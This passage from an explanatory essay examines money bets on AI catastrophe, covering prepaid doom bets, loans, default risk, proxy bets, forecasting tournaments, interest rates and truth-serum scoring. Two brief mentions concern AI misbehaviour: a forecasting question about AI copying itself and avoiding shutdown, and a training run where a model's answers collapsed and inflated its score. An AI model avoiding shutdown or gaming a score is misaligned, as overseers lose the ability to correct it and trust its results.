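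In bruce's contract, the break-even probability also depends on when a collapse might happen. Without discounting, a person who saw no chance of a collapse before July 2026 would expect to profit only if they put the chance of one by January 2028 above 57%. If they thought a collapse could happen only before July 2026, a chance of 33% would be enough.

The bets are also weak evidence of what the optimists believe. At a 3% discount rate, Caplan needed only a 73% chance of collecting to justify the first bet and a 56% chance to justify the second. He scoffs at the idea that AI will cause human extinction, but someone who thought extinction 40% likely by 2030 and trusted Colbourn to pay could have made the second bet too.

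Even *p* may include the chance of outcomes other than extinction. *Loans are bets on doom* points out that a post-scarcity utopia, in which nobody cares about money, has the same effect on the bettors' finances as the end of the world. Yudkowsky would still owe Caplan $200 in 2030, but he would not mind paying it. So a person who gave extinction a 5% chance and such a utopia a 45% chance would find a prepaid bet as attractive as someone who gave extinction a 50% chance.

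### How is it different from a loan?

In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. Neither he nor any other borrower would. *Loans are bets on doom* calculates that receiving $100 today and repaying $200 in ten years is the same as borrowing at about 7.2% a year, with all the interest due at the end.

This makes things awkward for the break-even formula, which compares the bet with doing nothing. A pessimist who wants money now can usually borrow it. Suppose a lender wants *m* dollars back for each dollar lent, on the same date as the bet. The pessimist will make either repayment only if the world survives, so choosing the loan saves an average of

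(1 − *p*) × (*k* − *m*).

As long as *m* is less than *k*, the loan is better for every value of *p* short of certainty.

Zach Stein-Perlman made this objection in the discussion under Grilo's post, arguing that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later, even at a high interest rate. By agreeing to repay €20,000, he stood to lose an extra €5,000 if the world survived. That is an expected loss of €500 if he put the chance of survival at 10%, and €4,500 if he put it at 90%, so neither belief explains the bet.

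Chow, Halperin and Mazlish similarly recommend borrowing cheaply today to anyone who thinks that financial markets are underestimating how soon powerful AI will arrive.

One old contract avoids the objection that such bets work like loans. A reader of Caplan's 2017 post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human goals and the world is not destroyed. Unlike a borrower, Yudkowsky owes nothing if nobody builds such an AI. Without discounting, the bet favors him if the chance that such an AI is built and the world survives is below 1%. He might put the chance that low because he expects the AI to kill everyone, but someone who thought superintelligence impossible would accept the same terms, so accepting them doesn't show that a person expects catastrophe.

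### Limited credit and a public promise

The loan objection holds only if the pessimist can borrow. Colbourn said he could not get a bank loan because he had no stable income, although he owned a rental house and other investments. He could borrow against cryptocurrency, and had already done so, at about 10% interest, which might rise above 15% over five years. Borrowing €10,000 for the length of his bet would mean repaying about €14,200 at 10% or €16,700 at 15%. Both are less than €20,000 plus inflation, but he would have to pledge assets as security and might lose them if prices fell sharply.

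Grilo instead answered the objection by arguing that a person should borrow from banks until the next loan would cost as much as the best available bet, and then use both. In his view, cheaper loans are a reason to refuse a worthwhile bet only if the person takes out those loans. But most people who can still borrow at 6% have no financial reason to bet at 21%, so the people who accept such bets will mostly have poor credit or some other motive.

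A person might also think it wrong to borrow from a bank while secretly expecting never to repay. Yudkowsky said in 2007 that he would be uncomfortable doing this unless the lender understood the reason. In a prepaid bet, the optimist understands the reason and has agreed to the terms.

The main advantage of a bet over a bank loan is that it can attract public attention. When someone suggested a loan, Colbourn replied that "the major motivation is signalling". He wanted to show that he took the danger seriously and to challenge people who dismissed it. He had offered to bet up to $250,000 and thought a small sum would attract less attention. He would have preferred to bet against an "effective accelerationist", someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, because he thought beating a fellow worrier would make a weaker impression. He would count the bet as a success if one more person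 came to share his concern about AI in the near future.

One reader thought it slightly bad for people to make public bets that lose money and recover the loss through publicity for their cause, and gave Srinivasan's million-dollar bitcoin bet as a worse example. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose. He gave himself a 50% chance of not having to repay, and he expected his investments to more than double. The expected return alone was reason enough to take the bet, because if his investments doubled after inflation by 2028, he could pay Grilo out of the proceeds.

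Colbourn also wanted the money for PauseAI, and he considered €10,000 in 2024 much more valuable than nearly twice as much at the end of 2027. A campaigner with a moderate estimate of the risk might agree, if they thought governments would make the important decisions soon. By Grilo's account, Colbourn thought extinction would probably come a little after January 2028, so he expected to lose slightly on the repayment alone. The bet is much stronger evidence that he cares a great deal about AI risk than that he assigns it any particular probability.

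Yudkowsky was more dismissive of his own bet. In a comment under Caplan's announcement, he explained that in 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one against a Google program beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and the other against Trump becoming president, while Caplan had kept winning. He joked that he had therefore decided to use Caplan's luck to save the world by getting him to bet on its survival. He wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", but added that reaching 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's powers. That joke is better evidence of his outlook than the $100.

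Caplan, the optimist in the 2017 bet, called it "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". He thought it highly unlikely that rates would rise that far, but vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday. He agreed with Hanson on this point.

### Will the pessimist pay?

Another of Caplan's readers, Ted Sanders, described the 2017 bet as a bet on the world's survival, on low interest rates and, most importantly, on both parties remembering to settle in 2030. The chance that the loser won't pay is called counterparty risk, and in a prepaid bet only the optimist bears it.

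Grilo calculated how much risk of default he could accept. The global share fund he invested in had historically returned about 5% a year after inflation. At that rate, €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 by the time Colbourn had to pay. Since the full repayment was worth €20,000, Grilo needed to expect to receive at least 60% of it. He expected 90%, based on what he knew about Colbourn. By his own estimates, the risk of default he could accept was about a million times the risk of extinction.

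The same reasoning shows when a deal is possible. Suppose the optimist sees no danger of extinction but a chance *f* that the pessimist will default, and both discount money at the same rate. The optimist will want a repayment of at least (1 + *d*)^*T*/(1 − *f*). A pessimist who intends to pay will promise at most (1 + *d*)^*T*/(1 − *p*). They can agree only if *p* is greater than *f*, that is, if the pessimist's probability of extinction is higher than the optimist's probability of default.

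Colbourn could meet that condition with someone who trusted him, but Hubinger would find it much harder. If his "greater than 10 percent" means 12%, he would need an optimist who was at least 88% sure of being paid by him in ten years, and even then the possible profit would be tiny. So prepaid bets work best for people with extreme beliefs, and we can infer very little when more moderate pessimists don't make them.

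Extreme beliefs also make people worse borrowers. Someone who is sure that the world will end has no reason to save money for afterwards, and may be bankrupt when the debt is due. Sasha, a commenter on Grilo's post, added that a pessimist with good intentions might default deliberately. If survival looks very unlikely, and more money might improve the odds, it could seem right to spend everything on prevention and deal with the creditor later. Colbourn rejected this, saying that people who destroy shared trust for a short-term gain are a large part of what makes AI dangerous. He also said that he valued his reputation more than the sums involved. But this only reassures people who know him, and when he first advertised his bet on Twitter, the only person who accepted staked about $30.

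Colbourn looked for ways to reassure strangers that he would pay. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract secured on his house probably couldn't be enforced. A trusted third party could hold the repayment, or software could hold it in cryptocurrency, but either would tie up his money for years. Paying charities directly seemed to make trust easier. The agreement with bruce includes a written deed for a conditional gift. bruce published the deed for others to adapt, but without any guarantee that a court would enforce it. The agreement also splits the repayment in two, so the donor doesn't have to wait until 2028 to find out whether Colbourn pays.

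### Is money any use if it has to be kept?

In the discussion of Colbourn's offer, Yudkowsky raised a problem with locking up the money for repayment. Suppose Colbourn has €20,000 and locks it away to guarantee that he will pay. He receives €10,000 from Grilo and spends it. If the world ends, he never gets to use the €20,000, and if it survives, he has to hand it over. Without the bet, he could have spent €10,000 of his own money and still had the other €10,000, so he is better off not betting whether or not the world ends.

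This changes if the locked money is invested and grows quickly. When the bet ends, Colbourn has whatever €20,000 has grown to, less the €20,000 he owes. Without the bet, he would have whatever €10,000 had grown to. The bet leaves him richer only if his investments more than double after inflation, in which case he has in effect bet on his investments. Stein-Perlman made roughly this point. Colbourn expected his investments to double, and he saw no problem with keeping half of his wealth for a future he thought had about a 50% chance.

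A prepaid bet can also help someone whose wealth is hard to spend. A reader of Jones's post pointed out that a person with a mortgage has both the borrowed money and a house to live in until the apocalypse. A pessimist with no savings could spend the optimist's money and repay it out of later wages. This pessimist gains most from a prepaid bet, but has nothing to offer the optimist as security.

Researchers can avoid these difficulties by paying people themselves. *The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with members of a religious group who expected the world to end on 21 May 2011. The researchers offered them prizes of varying amounts, payable before and after that date. Nobody had to repay anything, so the researchers took no credit risk. Interest also hardly matters when the predicted date is close, so a person who turns down a much larger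 sum payable a few weeks later probably does expect the world to end. People who worry about AI rarely name a day, and over ten or fifteen years impatience alone could explain the same choice.

### Would a sincere pessimist borrow heavily?

Caplan ended his 2026 post by using the loan objection against the pessimists. He had never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he thought they obviously would if they took their own views seriously. Cowen (2026) similarly argues in *Mistakes in financial economics* that people with such views should in some way be betting on falling stock prices, and that what they bet against reveals their "true soul".

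How much a sincere pessimist should borrow depends heavily on the probability they assign to extinction. On a loan at 5% a year above inflation, repaid in full after ten years, the borrower repays $1.63 for each dollar borrowed if the world survives. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within those ten years expects to repay $1.47 on average, as if the interest rate were 3.9%. The middle column of the table gives this effective rate for other probabilities.

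The last column is for a person who has a fixed sum to spend over two equal periods but may not live to see the second. It shows how much more this person should spend in the first period than someone who sees no danger, assuming that interest is zero and the value of spending grows with its logarithm.

| Chance of extinction | Effective rate on a 5% loan | Extra spending in first period |
|---|---|---|
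| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 5% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 11% |
| 50% | −2.0% | 33% |
| 90% | −17% | 82% |
| 99% | −34% | 98% |

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% should behave as if interest rates had fallen by about one percentage point. Few people would remortgage their house over that, and their friends wouldn't notice if they spent 5% more. At 90% or 99%, the change in behavior should be obvious. Caplan's challenge is therefore reasonable for people who are nearly certain of doom, but it is a weak argument against Hubinger or Hinton. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, complains that optimists call everyone with safety concerns a "doomer" and then wonder why these people don't act as if the world were doomed. He adds that the investment advice they have given him is mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia.

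*You can't really bet on doom* repeats the psychologist Paul Bloom's story about a computer scientist who said there was a 99% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within about ten years. When Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education, the scientist avoided the question.

A reader of the essay argued in defence that even if there is a 95% chance that the universe will disappear overnight, it still makes sense to plan for the other 5%, because only then will the plans matter. That justifies saving something, but less than everyone else saves. The person in the table would set aside about 5% of the money for the second period if they believed the chance of disaster was 95%, compared with half if they saw no danger.

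The essay gives more weight to social pressure. A campaigner who tells a minister that he has spent his pension on a farewell tour and a stocked bunker will not seem serious. Someone who mainly wants to persuade others may therefore gain more from living an ordinary life than from the extra spending. The timing is also uncertain. Someone who borrows until 2030 because they expect a catastrophe then will spend two years in debt if it comes in 2032.

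Some pessimists would rather use the money to prevent the disaster than to enjoy the time left. According to the essay, many prominent pessimists do put their time and money into trying to stop it, though we hear less about those who don't. Colbourn's conduct is a partial answer to Caplan, because Colbourn was acting on his belief, though not by having fun. He had borrowed against his cryptocurrency, was willing to sell a house if he lost a large enough bet, and had the proceeds of his bet with Grilo sent to a campaign.

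It is also unclear how people behave when they are certain they will die soon. *You can't really bet on doom* cites research on people with fatal diagnoses that finds moderate effects on their donations and investments, but surprisingly little change in their spending on anything except medical care. If most people who know they will die soon live much as before, an AI researcher who keeps paying into a pension may still be sincere about fearing catastrophe. The essay suggests that worried researchers could earn more trust by betting on events that would come before a catastrophe, when winning would still be worth something and others could see that they were right.

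## Can bets on nearer events stand in for a bet on catastrophe?

A proxy question is one that will be answered soon and that people use as evidence about a question that won't be. For example, whether US unemployment passes 8% in 2027 could be a proxy for whether AI will eventually wipe out humanity. Two people who disagree about extinction could bet on unemployment instead, and the winner could collect because the bet would probably be settled before any extinction.

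The result of a bet on a nearer event is evidence about extinction only if the two sides disagree about that event's probability because they disagree about extinction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the pessimists are right about AI and an 80% chance that the sceptics are. Some event has a 60% chance of happening by 2028 if the pessimists are right, and a 40% chance if the sceptics are. In 100 such cases, the pessimists would be right in 20, and the event would happen in 12 of those. The sceptics would be right in 80, and the event would happen in 32 of those. So if the event happens, the chance that the pessimists are right rises to 12 in 44, or about 27%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 8 in 56, or about 14%.

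The listener's estimate of the chance of extinction itself moves less. If the pessimists' view implies a 50% chance of extinction and the sceptics' view implies 1%, the listener's estimate would go from about 11% to either 14% or 8%.

The table shows how other events would change the listener's 20%.

| Chance of event if pessimists are right | Chance of event if sceptics are right | New figure if it happens | New figure if it doesn't |
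|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 71% | 19% |

The event in the last row would be very persuasive, but the listener sees only a 1.4% chance of it happening.

These calculations don't depend on the size of the bet. A large stake may convince the listener that the two sides really believe 60% and 40%, but it can't make the event a better test of who is right about extinction. Several proxies together could be a better test. If five unrelated events like the one in the second row all happened, the 20% would rise to about 65%. But most questions about AI depend on how fast the technology advances, so the listener may learn little more from five answers than from one.

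### Do pessimists and sceptics disagree about the near future?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions. Hadshar reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. (Extinction included any outcome with fewer than 5,000 people left.)

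The organisers held money in escrow to pay people in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-range forecasts, using a proper scoring rule. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, explained that this wouldn't work for forecasts about 2100 (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). For distant questions, the organisers instead paid people for predicting what other participants would say, and asked for their own beliefs without payment. The 3% and 0.38% are therefore stated probabilities, although the tournament offered prizes.

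Participants could also earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and that those who had been more accurate so far were neither more nor less worried about 2100 than the rest. The experts had done better on AI, however. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening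 by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Someone who had started with equal trust in the two groups' views of AI progress should, on that result alone, have raised their trust in the experts' view to about 79%.

But a sceptic can accept that AI is advancing quickly and still think extinction unlikely. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% if, by 2070, AI had become powerful enough to lift world output 15% above its previous record in a single year. Without that assumption, they had put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%. The assumption raised AI experts' estimate from 2% to 3%.

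*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when no result that could embarrass them is due soon. A more charitable explanation is that pessimists expect the danger to come from AI far more capable than today's. Either way, the two sides have few near-term events to bet on.

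### Eight weeks looking for a better question

In 2023 the institute asked 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this over eight weeks and the typical concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

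One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics saw only about a 1% chance of such a finding, but would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. For the sceptics, such a finding resembled the rare event in the last row of the table.

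The questions that mattered most to one side often mattered little to the other. Concerned participants wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while sceptics wanted to see whether AI would seek power in harmful ways or help to create lethal technologies. The answers to most questions about AI's abilities and near-term economic effects would have changed neither side's views much.

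### Bets on growth, jobs and AI's abilities

Those are the subjects people usually bet on. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expects AI to transform the world economy but doesn't know whether for better or worse. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan bets that nothing so dramatic will happen soon. Grilo (2025) makes a similar bet about American jobs in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* is a bet about what AI will be able to do, between Gary Marcus, a critic of today's AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. The largest of the four wagers is *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two allies bet against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho.

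The last column of the table gives the probability at which the person betting on change would break even. All four bets were still open in early December 2026.

| Bets on change | Bets against | Change side wins if | By end of | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, $1,000 | Caplan, $5,000 | World output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half | 2044 | 17% |
| Manheim, $1,000 | Grilo, $2,000 | US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027 | 2027 | 33% |
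| Brundage, $20,000 | Marcus, $2,000 | AI can do 8 of 10 listed tasks | 2027 | 91% |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen, $60,000 | Moll and Ho, $240,000 | US output per person rises 15% above its previous peak within a year | 2033 | 20% |

World output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period. But he wins after either a boom or a collapse, so the bet can't distinguish someone who expects AI to cure every disease from someone who expects it to kill most people. A win for MacAskill's side would be extraordinary news about the economy, but when the superforecasters were asked to imagine growth of about that much, they put the chance of extinction at 1%.

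Brundage and Marcus don't disagree much about AI's dangers. Brundage thinks AI development may need "brakes", and Marcus worries about rapid progress without similar progress in safety. Their bet covers ten AI tasks, ranging from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. The winner chooses which charity receives the loser's money, but both men have promised to donate their own sums whoever wins, so neither can save money by being right. They also ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, since he would break even on average with only a 9% chance of winning.

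Manheim's bet is hard to interpret for other reasons. In the discussion under Grilo's post, Manheim said he expected faster AI progress than most people did, but also a recession under Trump's economic policies. He thought the odds were close to fair and mainly wanted his pessimism on record. He also called the bet a hedge, because the money would be worth more to him if he was right. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so it would have to roughly double for him to win.

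Around the same time, traders on Kalshi saw a 60% chance that unemployment would pass 8% at some point before 2030, according to Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk*. That doesn't contradict Grilo, whose bet requires a high average over one particular year. The traders also saw a 45% chance of a recession in 2027, so many may have been thinking of an ordinary downturn.

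A higher threshold would rule out most recessions. The writer Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet that the American economy would look normal in February 2029. One condition was that unemployment be no higher than 18%, and people objected that he could hardly lose on that condition. In a comment under Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer replied that unemployment had reached 15% only five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI (the pandemic). Play-money traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave him a 60% chance of being right on every condition.

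Sometimes people find a question they sharply disagree on and still don't bet. Thomas Kwa, who also commented on Grilo's post, thought there was at least a 25% chance that world energy use would jump by 25% in a single year before 2035. Kwa said that AI experts typically put the chance at 30% and superforecasters at less than 1%. Grilo offered to bet $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000. Kwa expected to profit on average but declined, partly because financial markets would probably offer better odds on something so unlikely.

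### How have earlier AI bets turned out?

Matthew Barnett, who took an early lead in his bet with Caplan when GPT-4 passed Caplan's exam, underestimated AI progress in another bet. He and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of several AI milestones would be reached by January 2026. The list in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* includes a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a wide-ranging exam for language models, and a training run costing $1 billion. About a year after making the bet, Barnett wrote that he would very probably lose.

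A bet on a collapse of the AI industry ends this month. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) staked $5,000 against $25,000 on whether at least two of three things would happen by the end of 2026: OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, and Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion. Remmelt, who bet on a crash, later put the chance of winning at about one in eight, because it was hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving, but still thought a crash fairly likely in a broader sense. Someone who loses a proxy bet can keep the belief behind it by deciding that the terms were wrong.

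Alexander declared on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he had won a separate bet about AI. His readers discussed a harder test, in which an AI must watch any television programme and answer questions about it. One reader thought the testers would need an unpublished script, since a model could otherwise repeat what fans had written online. The judges in Marcus and Brundage's bet will face the same difficulty.

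In 2024 Gary Marcus also offered to bet against Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus says in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that the offer grew to $10 million with help from an investor. No bet was made, so the offer shows less about either man's beliefs than a smaller, actual bet would have.

### Who will be around to settle the bet?

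Bets on official statistics depend on somebody continuing to publish them. Grilo and Manheim's bet relies on a Federal Reserve database, and they hadn't agreed what to do if it stopped reporting unemployment. When a reader raised the possibility, Manheim suggested they could choose an arbiter or call off the bet. MacAskill and Moll's agreement provides for an arbiter if the government stops publishing figures for output per person. It also counts only humans as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

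No arbiter can help if the people who owe the money are dead or money has lost its value. This problem affects only the side betting on dramatic change. Someone on MacAskill's side risks $1 to win $4, so they need a 20% chance of winning to break even. If they think that in half of the cases where growth explodes, nobody will be able to pay or the money will be useless, they should bet only if they think explosive growth is more than 33% likely. Someone who refuses these odds may therefore give explosive growth a higher probability than someone who accepts them.

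The bet between Caplan and Karnofsky is weighted even further towards good outcomes, because most of Karnofsky's potential winnings depend on a boom. Caplan will judge the bet himself, and has promised to count goods that AI systems make for their own purposes. But neither side pays if either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is decided. If a catastrophe halved world output by killing half of humanity at random, there would be only a one in four chance that both survived.

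### Betting on protective policies

A 2026 proposal would have pessimists bet that a policy that might prevent a catastrophe will be adopted, such as an American moratorium on new data centres or an agreement on AI between the United States and China. A pessimist wins money if the policy is adopted, and then expects to live long enough to use it, but otherwise loses money they didn't expect to need for long.

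Suppose a pessimist thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing by 2030. They put their chance of surviving to enjoy their money at 90% if it passes and 30% if it doesn't, so a dollar is worth three times as much to them if it passes. By the formula for state-dependent money, they would pay up to 25 cents for a contract worth $1 if the moratorium passes. An optimist who also thinks it has a 10% chance would sell for anything over 10 cents. Their disagreement about the danger lets them trade even though they give the moratorium the same chance of passing.

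As with the AI company's employee, the price alone doesn't reveal the belief behind it. Someone who also gives the moratorium a 10% chance, but expects to have a 3% chance of surviving with it and 1% without it, would pay the same 25 cents. This is because the price depends on the ratio between the two chances of survival. Even an onlooker with a reliable estimate of the moratorium's chance of passing would learn only by what factor the pessimist thinks it would multiply the chance of survival.

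The pessimist also has to give up the money now. At the optimist's price of 10 cents, $1 buys ten contracts, which together pay $10 if the moratorium passes. The pessimist thinks there is a 9% chance that it will pass and they will survive to spend the winnings, so on average they get to spend 90 cents later instead of $1 today. The bet makes sense only for money they would otherwise have saved.

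Pessimists like Colbourn, who want money mainly to prevent the catastrophe, would need it most if a policy had narrowly failed or was too weak. A bet that paid out after a strong law passed might give them money when they needed it less. A moratorium might also pass only because an accident had shown that AI was more dangerous than people thought, which would make its passage less reassuring.

### Are investors already betting on the outcome?

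Bond investors bet on the future whether or not they think about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting either extinction or explosive growth should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. People who expect to be much richer later would like to spend some of that wealth now. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders. A simple version of the theory says that

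real rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + 2 × yearly growth in spending.

The 2 is an assumption about how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In the first version of the argument, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either powerful AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

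Like Caplan's challenge to borrow heavily, this argument works much better against predictions of near-certain doom than against claims of moderate risk. With no impatience and 1% growth, the formula gives an interest rate of 2%. If every investor agreed with Hubinger that there was a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, or about 1% a year, the rate would be about 3%. Interest rates can easily move by one percentage point for other reasons. Sustained growth of 10% a year would give a rate of 20%, which would be easy to notice, but a very high perceived risk of extinction could produce the same rate.

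Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what the growth lets people buy. If AI lets people buy more of what they already have, an extra dollar will matter less to them later. But if it creates something they badly want and can't buy today, such as a treatment for ageing, they may save more to afford it.

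People may also not bother to change their plans because they would gain too little. Suppose someone has $5 million to spend over 50 years and learns that the world has a 50% chance of ending in five. If they earn no interest and the value they get from spending grows with its logarithm, their best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that. But switching to this plan from a steady $100,000 a year would benefit them only about as much as a 3% rise in spending. Professional investors might notice what others ignore, but they can profit from a coming catastrophe only if other investors become worried and move prices before it happens.

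However, in Maresca's (2025) theoretical model, changing beliefs about AI could raise interest rates well before any breakthrough.

So far, news about AI seems to have had the opposite effect. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) looked at US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

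Under the simple theory, the average release lowered either investors' forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or a post-scarcity utopia) by about 0.1 points. If all 30 releases had the second effect and it lasted, the estimated yearly chance would have fallen by about three percentage points in total. It is hard to believe that investors thought the chance was that high in 2022.

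Other explanations don't require investors to have become less excited about AI. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth would bring the government much more tax revenue without much more spending, which would make its debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of that debt. Andrews and Farboodi also consider that AI might mostly enrich people who save a lot, which would increase demand for safe bonds. They say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

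In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), as Andrews and Farboodi describe the results, rates fell around the release of models that companies kept under their own control but rose around the release of those that anyone could download. Investors may fear the second kind more, or expect it to spread growth more widely. The theory predicts higher rates in both cases, so the rise doesn't show which explanation is right.

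## Can forecasts be rewarded when no one can check them?

Nobody will ever publish the true chance of extinction, so a bet on it can't be settled by checking a published figure, as a bet on unemployment can. Peer-based scoring instead compares a forecast with other people's answers. The organiser can therefore pay within days, without waiting for the outcome, while money is still worth as much as usual.

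The simplest method pays people for giving the same answer as someone else. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 methods and describes an early computer game in which two players scored if they gave a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably can't tell the species. An AI researcher paid for matching a colleague's estimate would likewise have a reason to report whatever number they expected the colleague to give.

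### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec, an economist and psychologist at MIT, proposed a cleverer method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what percentage of the group will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score as

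logarithm of (actual share choosing the answer ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

Suppose a funder asks a large group of AI researchers whether the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 10%. Before looking at the evidence, the researchers all expect that either 60% or 20% of the group will say yes, depending on how persuasive the evidence is, and they think the two outcomes are equally likely.

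A researcher who finds it persuasive should take that as a sign that others will too. With 100 researchers in each case, 80 would be persuaded in total, and 60 of them belong to the first case. So this researcher sees a 75% chance that 60% will say yes, and predicts 50% on average. By the same reasoning, an unpersuaded researcher sees a one in three chance of the first case and predicts about 33%. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are:

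| Answer | Score if 60% say yes | Score if 20% say yes | Average expected by a persuaded researcher | Average expected by an unpersuaded researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Both kinds of researcher do best by answering honestly. A persuaded researcher predicts that 50% of the group will answer "yes", but knows that unpersuaded colleagues will predict only 33%, which will lower the group's average prediction. The persuaded researcher therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. By the same reasoning, an unpersuaded researcher expects "no" to be more common than the group predicts.

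A minority answer can score higher than the majority answer. If the group predicted that 10% would say yes and 20% did, yes would score +0.69 and no would score −0.12.

### When does the truth serum stop working?

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists the assumptions behind Prelec's theorem. The group must be large. Roughly, its members must also start with the same beliefs, have no reason to expect some members to differ from others, and form their opinions independently given the state of the evidence. Pessimists and sceptics about AI probably don't start with the same beliefs.

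Prelec also identified two cases in which honesty loses its advantage, according to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the score to train AI language models. One is when people already know how common each opinion is. If everyone had seen a published survey showing that 40% of researchers would say yes, they would all predict 40%, and both answers would score zero. The other is when people give the same answer for different reasons. One researcher may say yes because they fear terrorists using AI, and another because they fear AI itself, so neither can use their own opinion to infer much about how many others will say yes.

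Honesty is also not the only stable outcome. If every researcher swapped yes and no in both their answers and their predictions, their scores would not change. The training paper describes a related failure, in which a model's answers collapsed onto one option but its predictions did not, which inflated the score. In the example above, if everyone said yes while still predicting 50%, each answer would score +0.69 regardless of the evidence.

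The method suits numerical forecasts poorly because it treats neighbouring ranges as unrelated answers. Lehmann describes a study that used it to score experts' forecasts of energy prices. For oil in Australia, predicting a rise of 11–25% or of more than 50% earned a high score, but predicting 26–50% earned a negative one.

### Was it the formula or the promise?

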